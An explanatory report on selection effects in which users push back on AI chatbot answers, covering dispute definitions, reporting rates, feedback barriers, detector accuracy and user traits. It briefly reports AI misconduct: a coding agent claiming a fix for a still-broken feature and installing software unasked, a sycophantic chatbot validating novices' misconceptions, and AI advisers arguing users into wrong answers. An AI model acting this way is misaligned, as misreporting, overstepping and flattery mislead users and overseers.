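# Selection Effects in Which Users Push Back on AI Answers

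## What pushback is and how often users give it

Pushback is any user message that doubts, disputes or rejects what an AI chat system produced, or that insists on the user's own position against it. One such message is a dispute. Developers can collect disputes from many users' conversation logs and read them together as evidence that an answer, or a whole model, is faulty. But users choose whether to send a dispute, so the people who do are not a random sample of everyone who saw the answer. Most people who see an answer record no view of it.

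Suppose 20,000 people ask a chatbot when a tax form is due, it tells them all 31 January, and 300 object. The tax office may have moved the deadline, in which case 300 people noticed the error and 19,700 either missed it or didn't bother to write. Or the date may be right, and the 300 are remembering last year's. Both explanations fit the count equally well. It's also debatable whether all 300 replies should count as objections, because some people wrote "No, it's 28 February", some only asked "Are you sure?", and some wanted the date for a different form.

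### What counts as pushback

Studies differ in which user messages they count. *Feedback by Design* (2026), which examines what stops people from giving useful feedback to chatbots, counts any later user message with evaluative, corrective or guiding content. This includes a request to keep a draft's introduction but shorten its methods, which guides the next version without disputing anything in the last one. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding agents (AI programs that write and run code for a person), counts only reactions against the agent's work or claims, in which the user corrects the agent, stops it before it finishes, or changes the approach because of what it did. It excludes messages that give the next instruction after finished work or supply information the agent could not have had. A question counts if the user is doubting a choice the agent made or pointing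 to a case the answer leaves out, so "Are you sure?" can count, depending on what came just before it.

The narrower definition suits a developer who wants to know whether an answer is wrong, but most of the frequency figures are based on a broader scheme. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback that users give unprompted into five categories. The examples below apply the categories to the tax form, and the last column gives the number of cases one of the three researchers found by reading real conversations.

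| Category | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "I meant, when do I have to send the form in?" | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | "No, the deadline moved to 28 February." | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | "That's incorrect." | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Is it the same date if I file online?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

Only the two "make aware" categories are clearly disputes, and they account for 31 of the 101 cases. A user who rephrases a request may have got a bad answer or worded the question badly the first time. A user who asks for clarification usually wants more of the same kind of answer, and Don-Yehiya and her co-authors treat these messages as a sign that the answer was heading in the right direction. The line between clarification and dispute isn't clean, however, since their instructions to the automatic labeller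 list "Are you sure?" as a request for clarification.

Don-Yehiya and her co-authors took most of their categories from an earlier scheme but dropped its category for users who ignore an error and carry on. They did so because such a message contains no feedback, and because nobody can recognise the case without first knowing that the previous answer was wrong. For the same reasons, a log of user messages alone doesn't show which users ignored an error.

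A change of taste can look exactly like a correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. This has the form of "make aware with correction", but it gives no reason to change the recipe for the next person. The researchers had a language model judge whether each piece of negative feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. A human who reviewed 165 of these verdicts agreed with 86.1% of them, so the figure is rough, but roughly half of what looks like criticism concerns one person's wishes.

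Users can also rate answers with buttons, but a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user disliked the length, the tone or the facts. In a written dispute, a user usually says what is wrong, and disputes with coding agents can be very specific. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with such agents, includes a user who pointed out a data field the agent had overlooked, one who undid the agent's work and asked for a completely different approach, and one who sent a screenshot of a feature that was still broken after the agent had reported a successful fix. Another user had asked for an edit to a text file and interrupted the agent when it began installing software. The screenshot is much stronger evidence than "That's incorrect", although a tally of disputes would count them equally.

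### How the rate depends on the definition

The best-known frequency figure, that about 30% of chats contain feedback, comes from the hand count in the table. An annotator took the first 300 multi-turn conversations (those in which the user wrote more than once) from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 collection of a million conversations with 25 models. After the annotator dropped offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained feedback, which is closer to 35% than 30%. A second annotator reread part of the sample, and the two agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

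If only outright disputes count, the rate falls by more than half. The 31 "make aware" messages appear in at most 31 of the 223 conversations, or 14%. Those 223 conversations also exclude every user who asked one question and left. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran an automatic version of their method over the full collection, it found feedback in 115,312 of 334,319 multi-turn conversations, about a third, but in only about 12% of all one million conversations. Checked against the hand count, only 43% of what the automatic method extracted was correct, and it found 58% of the true cases.

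The effect of how feedback is defined is clearest in WildChat, a set of conversations with the 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT models, because three teams have measured feedback in it.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label each user message in 148,715 multi-turn conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 conversations (9.1%) and satisfaction in 5,447 (3.7%). GPT-4 marked 4.4% of the 628,467 individual messages as dissatisfied. Half of the dissatisfaction signals that human annotators examined were requests for revision, and about a fifth pointed out a factual error, which would mean that roughly one message in a hundred complained about facts. These rates of dissatisfaction are probably too low, since in a test on 50 conversations GPT-4 caught only 48.4% of the dissatisfied messages that human annotators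 had found. The test conversations were much longer than average, so the miss rate may be different for the rest.

The automatic method of Don-Yehiya and her co-authors, with its five broader categories, found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same five categories but labelled by hand every user turn after the first. In 34 conversations sampled at random from WildChat, 30 of the 34 second turns contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 turns from the fifth onward.

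The share of WildChat conversations with feedback is 9%, 49% or at least 88%, depending on who counts and how. Part of the spread comes from the wording of the categories. Liu and colleagues treat a message like "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, reasoning that the first plot didn't fully satisfy the user. A developer looking for wrong answers would probably not count it. Part comes from who does the labelling, because people catch more than software does. The best prompt that Liu and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback turns they had marked by hand. The sample of 34 conversations is also small, and with about six user turns in each, it over-represents long exchanges in which people go back and forth over a result. Liu and colleagues also labelled 74 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found feedback in well over half of the later turns.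 But they had picked conversations that the 2024 hand count had already marked as containing feedback, so these data show where in a conversation feedback falls but can't show how common it is.

Users click feedback buttons far less often than they express dissatisfaction in words. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined the logs of a coding assistant inside Google for 372 developers between March and May 2025. The developers rated responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, spread over some 2% of conversations. Since that total includes approval, the rate of thumbs-down clicks must be lower still. A language model that classified the sentiment of each message in the same logs marked about 7% of turns as negative, so the buttons alone would have given a very small sample of users' complaints.

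None of the chat figures describes a current model. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both date from 2023, and the model behind the largest share of the LMSYS conversations that Liu and colleagues studied was Vicuna-13B, a small open model of that year. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors expected feedback to become more common as models improve, because users would expect more and talk more naturally. Their evidence was a comparison with a 2019 chatbot dataset, in which a sample of 100 conversations held 48 errors but only 11 instances of feedback. That comparison can't settle the question, because the two collections had different users and purposes. The 2019 sample is more useful as one of the few in which somebody counted the errors as well as the feedback.

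### Why complaints outnumber thanks

In the data that Don-Yehiya and her co-authors extracted automatically, negative feedback outnumbered positive by about 15 to 1. They didn't find this surprising, since correcting a model may get the user a better answer and thanking it has no such benefit. Nam and colleagues found about seven negative turns for every positive one. They offer nearly the same explanation, that users often have to complain or refine a request to get an improved response but rarely have to praise one.

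The ratio of negative to positive feedback also depends on the definition. The hand count has 92 negative cases and 9 positive, about 10 to 1. Without rephrasings and clarifications, it has 31 negative and 9 positive, a little over 3 to 1. The ratio in WildFeedback is similar to the lower figure, with 27,711 dissatisfied messages and 8,186 satisfied ones. Negative feedback outnumbers positive in all of these counts, so the explanation depends less on the definition than the ratio does.

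Ratings of interaction quality, by contrast, are mostly positive. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a summary of research on ChatGPT usage, reports that "good" interactions were about three times as common as "bad" ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. However, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the same research, notes that human annotators judging interaction quality agreed at a kappa of only 0.13, which is close to chance. The ratings also measure how well an interaction seemed to go, and an interaction can go well without the user offering thanks. Most answers may therefore satisfy the people who get them even though most of the people who comment are complaining.

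### The statistical terms

A **selection effect** is a distortion that occurs when how cases get into the data is related to what the data are supposed to measure. Asking people at the door of a gym how often they exercise will produce a high average, and asking more people there won't correct it. The 15 to 1 ratio has the same problem if it is read as a measure of how often the models failed.

**Exposure** is the number and kind of users who saw an answer, whether or not they responded. In the tax form example, 300 objections from 20,000 readers is a rate of 1.5%, but the same number from 1,000 readers would be 30%. The kind of reader also matters, since accountants and first-time filers would react differently to a wrong date.

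The **likelihood ratio** measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. Here it is the number of times more probable the observation is if the answer is wrong than if it is right. Take a smoke alarm that sounds on 90% of evenings with a fire and, thanks to burnt toast, on 1% of evenings without one. Its likelihood ratio is 90, and people are right to get up. If toast set it off on 45% of ordinary evenings, the ratio would be 2 and the same noise would mean very little. For a single user's dispute,

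$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{dispute} \mid \text{answer wrong})}{P(\text{dispute} \mid \text{answer right})} = \frac{\text{reporting rate}}{\text{false dispute rate}}$$

The reporting rate is the share of users shown a wrong answer whose objection ends up in the data, and the false dispute rate is the share of users shown a correct answer who dispute it anyway. If the two rates are equal, a dispute carries no information about whether the answer is wrong. Of the frequency figures above, only the 2019 chatbot sample helps estimate either rate. Its 11 instances of feedback against 48 errors suggest a reporting rate of at most 23%, and less if some of the 11 were only rephrasings or requests for clarification. It gives no false dispute rate. The other figures give neither rate because they don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Nam and colleagues make the same point about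 their own measure, noting that a developer may be frustrated by a correct response and satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

The remaining terms concern the people who don't respond. Statisticians sort missing data by what the gaps depend on.

- Data are **missing completely at random** when the gaps have nothing to do with anything of interest. A courier drops a box of completed questionnaires in a river. The survey is smaller, but the remaining answers are still a fair sample.
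- Data are **missing at random**, a confusing name, when the gaps depend only on things the researcher has recorded. Older people skip an online survey about bus services more often than younger people do, but among people of the same age, those who skip it and those who answer hold the same views. A researcher who knows everyone's age can correct for the difference.
- Data are **missing not at random** when the gaps depend on the missing value itself, even after the researcher has taken everything recorded into account. In a survey about alcohol, the heaviest drinkers leave the question blank because they drink heavily. Knowing their age and occupation doesn't recover the answer.

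In pushback data, the missing values are the verdicts that silent users would have given on the answers. If a server fault deleted an hour of logs at an arbitrary time, the lost verdicts would be missing completely at random. If people typed fewer objections on phones than on laptops, and the device had no other connection with what they thought, the missing verdicts would be missing at random. But the explanation for the 15 to 1 ratio implies that verdicts are missing not at random. Users who are content with an answer have less reason to write than users who aren't, so whether a verdict reaches the log depends on the verdict itself. Shi and colleagues list this among the limitations of their dataset, which draws on conversations with feedback signals and probably under-represents satisfied users.

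## The steps between a wrong answer and a recorded dispute

Suppose the tax deadline really has moved to 28 February and the chatbot still tells everyone 31 January. Before one person's objection can count as evidence against that answer, six things have to happen in order:

1. The person uses this chatbot instead of, say, phoning the tax office.
2. They ask it when the form is due.
3. They notice that the date is wrong.
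4. They care enough to say so.
5. They say it in a form that the system records.
6. Whoever builds the dataset keeps the conversation.

Each step filters users, because some drop out and may differ from those who continue. The dataset looks much the same wherever they drop out. Someone who believed a wrong date, someone who noticed the error but ignored it, and someone who complained on social media all appear as users with no objection, if they appear at all.

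A wrong answer reaches only people who use the chatbot and ask the question, and these people differ between the two collections behind most of the frequency figures. Liu and colleagues explain that the LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same question. The WildChat conversations come from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. People testing a model are probably more likely to look for mistakes than people who want an email drafted, so the same wrong answer could draw more disputes in one collection than in the other.

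### The reporting rate as a product

The remaining four steps determine the reporting rate. They reduce to three factors if "speaking" covers both caring enough and writing something, and "recording" covers both the form of the objection and what the dataset builder keeps:

$$\text{reporting rate} = P(\text{notice} \mid \text{shown a wrong answer}) \times P(\text{speak} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{record} \mid \text{speak})$$

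Each factor is a share of the people who passed the previous step, so their product is exactly the share of readers whose disputes are recorded. If 20% of the 20,000 readers notice the wrong date, a quarter of those 4,000 write an objection, and 30% of those 1,000 objections reach the dataset, the developer has 300 disputes. The developer would also have 300 if only 3% of readers noticed, half of them wrote, and every objection reached the dataset, so the developer can't tell from the count whether 4,000 people noticed the error or 600.

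A user's traits can affect one step without affecting the others. Knowing tax law helps a person notice a wrong date in a tax answer but doesn't make them more inclined to tell the chatbot. If accountants noticed the error 90% of the time and mentioned it 5% of the times they noticed, their reporting rate would be 4.5%, and the best-informed readers would be nearly absent from the data. A short temper makes people quicker to complain but no better at spotting errors. The language a person writes in may affect only whether the dataset keeps the message.

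Other traits affect two steps at once. Confident users may check an answer against what they already believe and feel entitled to contradict it, while deferential users may do neither. The numbers in this table are invented and based on perfect recording.

| | Confident users | Deferential users |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 60% | 10% |
| Mention it, having noticed | 50% | 20% |
| Objection recorded, once made | 100% | 100% |
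| Reporting rate | 30% | 2% |

Confident users are 6 times as likely as deferential users to notice an error and 2.5 times as likely to mention one they notice, which makes them 15 times as likely to report an error. Fixing only one step would still leave a large gap. If deferential users mentioned every error they noticed, their reporting rate would rise only to 10%, because an interface that makes objecting easy doesn't help people who believed the answer. If they noticed as many errors as confident users do but stayed as reluctant to mention them, the rate would be 12%.

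Averaging each factor over all users and then multiplying the averages also gives the wrong reporting rate. With equal numbers of confident and deferential users, the average noticing rate and the average willingness to speak are both 35%, which would give a reporting rate of about 12%. The true rate is 16%, halfway between 30% for confident users and 2% for deferential users. It is higher because six out of seven people who notice are confident, so 46% of those who notice speak, rather than 35%. A developer who asked all users how willing they are to object would get the wrong factor, since the formula needs the willingness of users who notice an error.

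There is some evidence from real conversations that users' traits matter as well as the bot's errors. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, found that users' expressed dissatisfaction rose and fell with the bot's errors. But some kinds of complaint, such as objections about privacy or offensiveness, also depended on the user's attitudes and on earlier dissatisfaction that the bot had not dealt with. Attitudes could affect whether users see a fault as well as whether they complain about it, since a person who doesn't mind an intrusive question may not consider it a fault.

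### How often users let an error pass

To measure the reporting rate, researchers have to find the errors first and then look at how users responded. *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback* (Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues, 2023) did this for six dialogue datasets, including the Self-Feeding Chatbot collection of 60,000 open-ended conversations between people and a 2019 bot. Its categories for users' reactions include "ignore and continue", the one that Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out of their scheme.

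Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite 11 instances of feedback to 48 errors from this collection, which implies a reporting rate of at most 23%. Petrak and colleagues' published table lists 46 errors, 35 of which users ignored, but this barely changes the rate.

But the rate is too low because of how Petrak and colleagues drew the sample. They collected 67 sentences in which users reacted to an error, such as "I don't like that", then used software to find conversations with similar sentences. They read 100 of the conversations that matched and 100 that didn't. The figure of 11 comes from the conversations that didn't match, so the search had already removed most of the users who objected. In the matching conversations, users ignored only 4 of 92 errors.

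Matching conversations made up 26.6% of the collection. Weighting the two samples by their shares gives an estimate for the whole.

| User's reaction | Matching sample | Non-matching sample | Weighted, per 100 conversations | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the error | 4 | 35 | 26.8 | 46% |
| Asked for clarification | 51 | 8 | 19.4 | 33% |
| Pointed it out, no correction | 34 | 2 | 10.5 | 18% |
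| Pointed it out, with correction | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3% |
| All errors | 92 | 46 | 58.2 | 100% |

Users ignored a little under half of the errors instead of three quarters. The reporting rate is about 21% if only outright objections count and about 54% if requests for clarification count too. Some of those requests should count, since they include "Are you sure?" The estimate is based on 200 conversations. Several people labelled some of them, and their agreement on the user's reaction was only 0.40 to 0.48 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa.

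These figures probably depend more on whether users speak up than on whether they notice errors. Of the 138 errors in the two Self-Feeding samples, the bot ignored the user's question in 67 and changed the subject for no reason in 62. Only 3 were factual errors. Users don't need outside knowledge to see that a bot has ignored their question, so most of those who carried on had presumably noticed and chosen not to object. To notice a wrong tax date, a user has to know the right one or look it up, so the noticing factor could be far smaller. A user who believes the deadline is 31 January and files by then may never find out that they had another month. The reporting rate for confident factual errors in today's chatbots could therefore be well below the Self-Feeding rate, though those samples can't show by how much.

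Petrak and colleagues also found that people were direct and often harsh when they objected to bots, but hinted at disagreement with other people so politely that labellers could barely agree on where it was. If people talk to newer chatbots more as they would to a person, more of their objections may be polite hints, which are harder to recognise in a log.

### What stops people from noticing or speaking

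*Feedback by Design* draws on 30-minute interviews with 16 people. Eleven were experienced users from large technology companies and universities, who used chatbots for work such as coding, research and writing. The other five included school teachers, retired people and high-school graduates, who mostly asked for things like medical help or clothing recommendations. The researchers analysed the interviews using Grice's maxims, principles for cooperative conversation (be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative), and identified four barriers to useful feedback, each of which comes partly from the chatbot and partly from the user.

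Difficulty verifying answers mainly affects whether users notice errors. Chatbots make claims without evidence that users can easily check, so users check less. One participant looked only at the high-level structure of an output, calling this "more of a gut check", and another admitted to copying and pasting answers when short of time.

Two barriers mainly affect whether users voice an objection. In the first, which the researchers call common ground, the chatbot loses track of the goal and the user gives up on bringing it back. Participants restarted the conversation, switched to another model or finished the job themselves, and one stopped giving feedback once a system had got basic things wrong more than twice. In a log, such a conversation just ends. The second barrier is communication. Chatbots rarely ask what the user meant, and users often can't put the problem into words. Several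 participants said it was hard to explain why a response was wrong.

The barrier of informativeness makes the messages that users do send less useful. When the chatbot does too little or too much, the user replies with something like "try again". That reply may reach the log, but it gives a developer almost no useful information. Many participants said they replied this way out of laziness.

Four of the five inexperienced users said they hadn't known they could give feedback, and some added that ChatGPT had never asked for any. These people would drop out at the speaking step however wrong the answer was. With 16 participants, the interviews can show that each barrier exists but not how many users it stops.

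In a second study, 20 people each wrote one text with ChatGPT and another with a modified version, FeedbackGPT, which let them comment on highlighted passages, compare answers side by side and open a panel of clarifying questions. They requested a specific change in 91% of their feedback messages with FeedbackGPT, compared with 66% with ChatGPT, and referred to the goal of the task in 58%, compared with 32%. The average message grew from 242 characters to 585, but some of the extra length may be quoted text, because FeedbackGPT attached highlighted passages to users' messages. The messages didn't become significantly clearer.

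These measures all describe the messages people sent. The researchers didn't record how many errors participants noticed or what share of those they mentioned, so the study doesn't show that the reporting rate rose. Objecting still took effort, since nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback remained on them. The researchers acknowledge that their own results are subject to selection, because they come from people who volunteered for a demanding session and finished it.

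### What the interface lets users say

Chat interfaces also have buttons and forms for feedback, and their design affects who uses them. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed the feedback features then available. Of the respondents, 76.0% had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 62.9% had answered when ChatGPT asked whether a regenerated answer was better, worse or the same. Only 29.0% had written a comment.

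As the researchers say, these percentages are not estimates for ChatGPT users in general. They sought people who had submitted feedback and used a screening question about it to choose some of the participants. Just over half of those who used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. In the logs of Google's coding assistant that Nam and colleagues examined, developers rated 0.6% of turns. Sessions and turns are different units, and people may overstate how often they rate answers, but a gap that large suggests that the survey reached people who do so unusually often.

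The ranking of the three features by use is more informative than the percentages. Comments were used least, although only they let users explain what was wrong. The comment box appeared only after a user clicked one of the thumbs, so developers who read the comments see feedback only from users who took both steps.

Of the 78 respondents who had used none of the three features, 34.6% said they didn't know the option existed, which was the most common reason. This agrees with what the inexperienced interviewees said in *Feedback by Design*, even though the survey's respondents were mostly young and frequent users.

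Cooper and Zafiroglu also point out that users couldn't change their feedback once they had submitted it, even if they learned something new. This matters when users discover an error late. If the tax deadline had moved earlier instead of later, some people would find out only when they were fined, weeks after giving the answer a thumbs-up. Their approval of the wrong date would stay in the data.

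Some people object in places the developer's logs don't cover. About a fifth of the respondents, 103 people, had shared feedback about ChatGPT through other channels, most often X (formerly Twitter), followed by Facebook and Reddit. Any of them who complained about a wrong answer only in those channels had noticed the error and spoken up, but the recording factor for that objection was zero.

### What detectors and dataset builders lose

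When users object in ordinary messages, developers usually rely on software to find the objections. Two measures describe how well it does. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are feedback, and recall is the share of real feedback that the software flags. If both are known, a developer can correct a raw count:

$$\text{true count} = \text{flagged count} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

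Don-Yehiya and colleagues' detector had a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Its total was still only a third too high, at 134 passages against 101 in the hand count, because the cases it missed offset many of its false alarms. Many of the false alarms were debatable. In one, a user asked how the model worked and then whether they could make it on their own computer, which could be a new question or a sign that the first answer had left something out.

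The choice of detector can affect the count more than any plausible change in users' behaviour. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini with two prompts over fully labelled conversations. The results below cover all feedback, not only disputes.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Messages flagged per 100 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt, from Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 76.0% | 27.0% | 36 |
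| New prompt, with examples | 61.1% | 35.9% | 59 |

The last column follows from the formula. A developer who switched from the earlier prompt to the new one would see recorded feedback rise by about two thirds even if users behaved exactly as before. Recall also depends on the test conditions. The new prompt's recall was 69.2% on short excerpts that always ended in feedback, about twice its recall on whole conversations. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since two human labellers reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback at all.

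The correction formula gives the right total only if the detector misses all kinds of objection equally often, which may not be the case. On the hand-labelled conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' detector never used the category "make aware without correction", which held 13 of the 31 outright disputes in the hand count. The detector may have flagged some of them under another label, but a tally of that category would have shown zero. The loss would have been much greater in the Self-Feeding samples, where 36 of the 40 outright objections came without a correction.

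Missing terse objections skews the data towards errors that users know how to correct and users confident enough to correct them. People can correct a date if they know the right one, but when code crashes or a link leads nowhere, they may only be able to say "That doesn't work". Less confident users may also object without giving a correction. In the invented example, suppose that confident users always supply a correction, which the detector catches 60% of the time, while deferential users only write "That's wrong", which it never catches. The reporting rates of 30% and 2% would become recorded rates of 18% and zero. If 1,000 users of each kind saw the error, 20 deferential users would object and none of their objections would be recorded.

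If a detector missed objections to right and wrong answers equally often, the reporting rate and the false dispute rate would shrink in the same proportion. There would be fewer disputes, but each would be as strong a piece of evidence as before. There is no particular reason to expect equal losses, though. People who mistakenly dispute a correct answer often have a specific alternative in mind, such as last year's deadline, and would write the kind of message that the detector finds more easily.

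The last losses happen when researchers clean the data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped about a quarter of their first 300 conversations because they were non-English or offensive. Both exclusions are sensible because they protect annotators and keep the labels reliable, but dropping offensive conversations probably removes a disproportionate share of disputes, since angry users are more likely to swear. One interviewee in *Feedback by Design* said they usually yell at the system three or four times before giving up and starting a new chat.

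## Which users dispute AI answers

The confident and deferential users in the last section's table were invented. The evidence about real users comes from surveys, experiments in which people accept or reject AI advice, and counts of conversations. None of it directly compares the reporting rates of different kinds of users, so the evidence for each supposed skew depends on how closely what the researchers measured resembles sending an objection.

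### Confidence

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked each person to describe three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For each example, respondents said whether they had thought critically and rated, on a five-point scale, their confidence that they could do the task themselves, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples.

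The researchers then estimated the relationship between each kind of confidence and critical thinking, holding the other factors constant. Each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds that the respondent had thought critically (odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). An additional point of self-confidence was associated with about 30% higher odds, and an additional point of confidence in evaluating the output with about 36% higher odds. For a task with a 60% chance of critical thinking, the chance would become roughly 43%, 66% and 67%, respectively. The evidence is strongest for confidence in the AI, as the other two results are only just statistically significant.

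People's overall trust in generative AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included their confidence in the AI for the specific task. This suggests that confidence depends partly on the combination of user and task, so an accountant who questions everything a chatbot says about tax may believe whatever it says about vaccines. It also depends partly on the person, since respondents who generally reflected more on their work were more likely to report thinking critically about AI output.

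People can think critically about an AI answer without objecting to it, and much of what respondents described happened outside the chat. Of the 319 respondents, 114 compared the output with external sources, 45 changed its style themselves and 36 used only the parts they wanted. One respondent, who directs concerts, found the AI's suggested repertoire too American and chose something more suitable. A chat log might not show that decision. Self-confident people may therefore notice more errors but have less need to mention them, because they can fix the output on their own. The survey supports the idea that confidence affects whether people notice errors, but it doesn't settle whether confident users speak up more.

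Experiments give more direct evidence about disputes because they record what people do when an AI contradicts them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. In most conditions the adviser was an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. In all four experiments, participants who were more confident at the start were less likely to give in. In the third, the odds of giving in were about a quarter lower for every extra ten points of confidence on a 100-point scale.

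This agrees with older research on advice from people. As *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) summarises it, people accept less advice when they trust their own first judgement and more when the task is hard or the adviser seems reliable. The link between confidence and resistance to advice is the best-supported skew in this section.

However, confident people were still often persuaded. In the fourth experiment, participants' average confidence in the answers they discussed was about 90%, yet the AI adviser (OpenAI's GPT-5) prevailed in 83% of discussions, compared with 65% for human advisers. Those advisers were trying to win an argument, unlike a chatbot giving a tax date, so the percentages probably don't apply to ordinary use. The experiments measured whether people kept their own answer, but someone who does so privately may not bother to tell a chatbot that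 it is wrong.

Confidence can also change during the conversation. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more self-confidence than those who received none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. Participants became more confident even when the advice contradicted their own tentative belief. Someone who is unsure of the tax deadline and reads a fluent wrong answer may therefore come away sure of the wrong date. A survey that recorded their confidence afterwards would count them as confident, but they would see no reason to dispute the answer.

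### Expertise and overconfidence

When confident users dispute an answer, it matters a great deal to the developer whether they are right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports an experiment on people who overestimate their own ability. It uses a classification of what can happen when a person and an AI initially disagree and one of them is right. The last column of the table applies this classification to the tax form.

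| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Person's final answer | Name of the pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Positive self-reliance | An accountant rejects an outdated deadline |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative AI reliance | An accountant accepts the outdated deadline |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Negative self-reliance | A user insists on last year's deadline |
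| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive AI reliance | A user gives up last year's deadline |

People who keep their own answer have a reason to dispute the AI's, whether they are right or wrong. Expertise should make justified disputes more common and mistaken ones rarer, while overconfidence should make mistaken ones more common.

In the experiment, people answered logic questions in batches of six, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice, which was right on four of the six. After each batch they estimated how many they had got right, and the researchers compared this estimate with the real score. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a later paper on AI use and self-assessment, reports that those of the 249 participants who overestimated themselves relied too little on the AI. Overconfidence thus led people to reject good advice, which in a chat would tend to make them dispute correct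 answers.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, 90 students who answered the 30 questions without advice were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but their average confidence was 64%. The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, so the gap between confidence and accuracy would be smaller for most everyday questions.

The last discussion in their fourth experiment nearly separates knowledge from confidence. The adviser always disagreed with the participant, whose initial answer was equally likely to be right or wrong. Average confidence in these answers was 90%. The table gives the share of participants who didn't give in.

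| Adviser | Participant's first answer was right | Participant's first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 37% | 22% |
| Human | 67% | 35% |

People who were right resisted persuasion more often, so resistance was some evidence that a person was right. But the difference was smaller against an AI than against a human, and for the AI it narrowly missed statistical significance in a sample of only 140 discussions. More than three in five people who had been confident of the right answer still abandoned it after talking with the AI. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues found that advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident.

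There is less evidence that real experts catch more errors in ordinary chatbot use, and most of it is people's own opinion of their skill. Most participants interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on a subject they knew. One went by whether the wording seemed odd. These reports leave out errors that people never noticed, so they probably overstate how well people do. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 58 respondents described trouble inspecting AI output, for reasons such as not knowing enough about the subject. This also supports the idea that experts catch more errors, because these respondents knew they couldn't judge the answer.

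Knowing a subject also doesn't mean knowing how chatbots fail. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten domain experts who tested a system for answering scholarly questions. When the system gave full citations, only one expert set out to check whether they were correct. The others found incorrect citations by accident, if at all. The researchers suspect that the experts weren't familiar with invented citations and had too little time to check them. Similarly, an accountant might spot a wrong deadline immediately but miss a broken link to the form because they never click it.

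Novices can miss faults that affect their own results. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) compared two chatbots that helped novices with a complex problem, one that tended to validate their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Participants did significantly better with the chatbot that corrected them, but rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no sign of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. People who rate a misleading assistant as highly as a good one are unlikely to write in to complain about it.

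Expertise should therefore raise the reporting rate for some errors and lower the false dispute rate, while confidence without expertise may raise both. But these studies didn't compare how many experts and how many novices wrote back to object when shown the same wrong chatbot answer. A developer would need that comparison to know how much more weight to give an expert's dispute than a novice's.

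### Heavy use

People who use chatbots a lot might dispute answers more because they know how the systems fail, or less because they have come to rely on them. The largest set of figures that seems relevant is in Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used Claude to search 9,830 conversations on its chat site for 11 behaviours that it regards as signs of skilled use, such as checking facts. The conversations all had several exchanges and came from one week in January 2026.

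In 8,424 of the 9,830 conversations with Claude (85.7%), the user built on earlier exchanges to refine the work instead of accepting the first response. Anthropic calls this iteration and refinement. Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in these conversations as in the other 1,406, and pointed out missing context four times as often.

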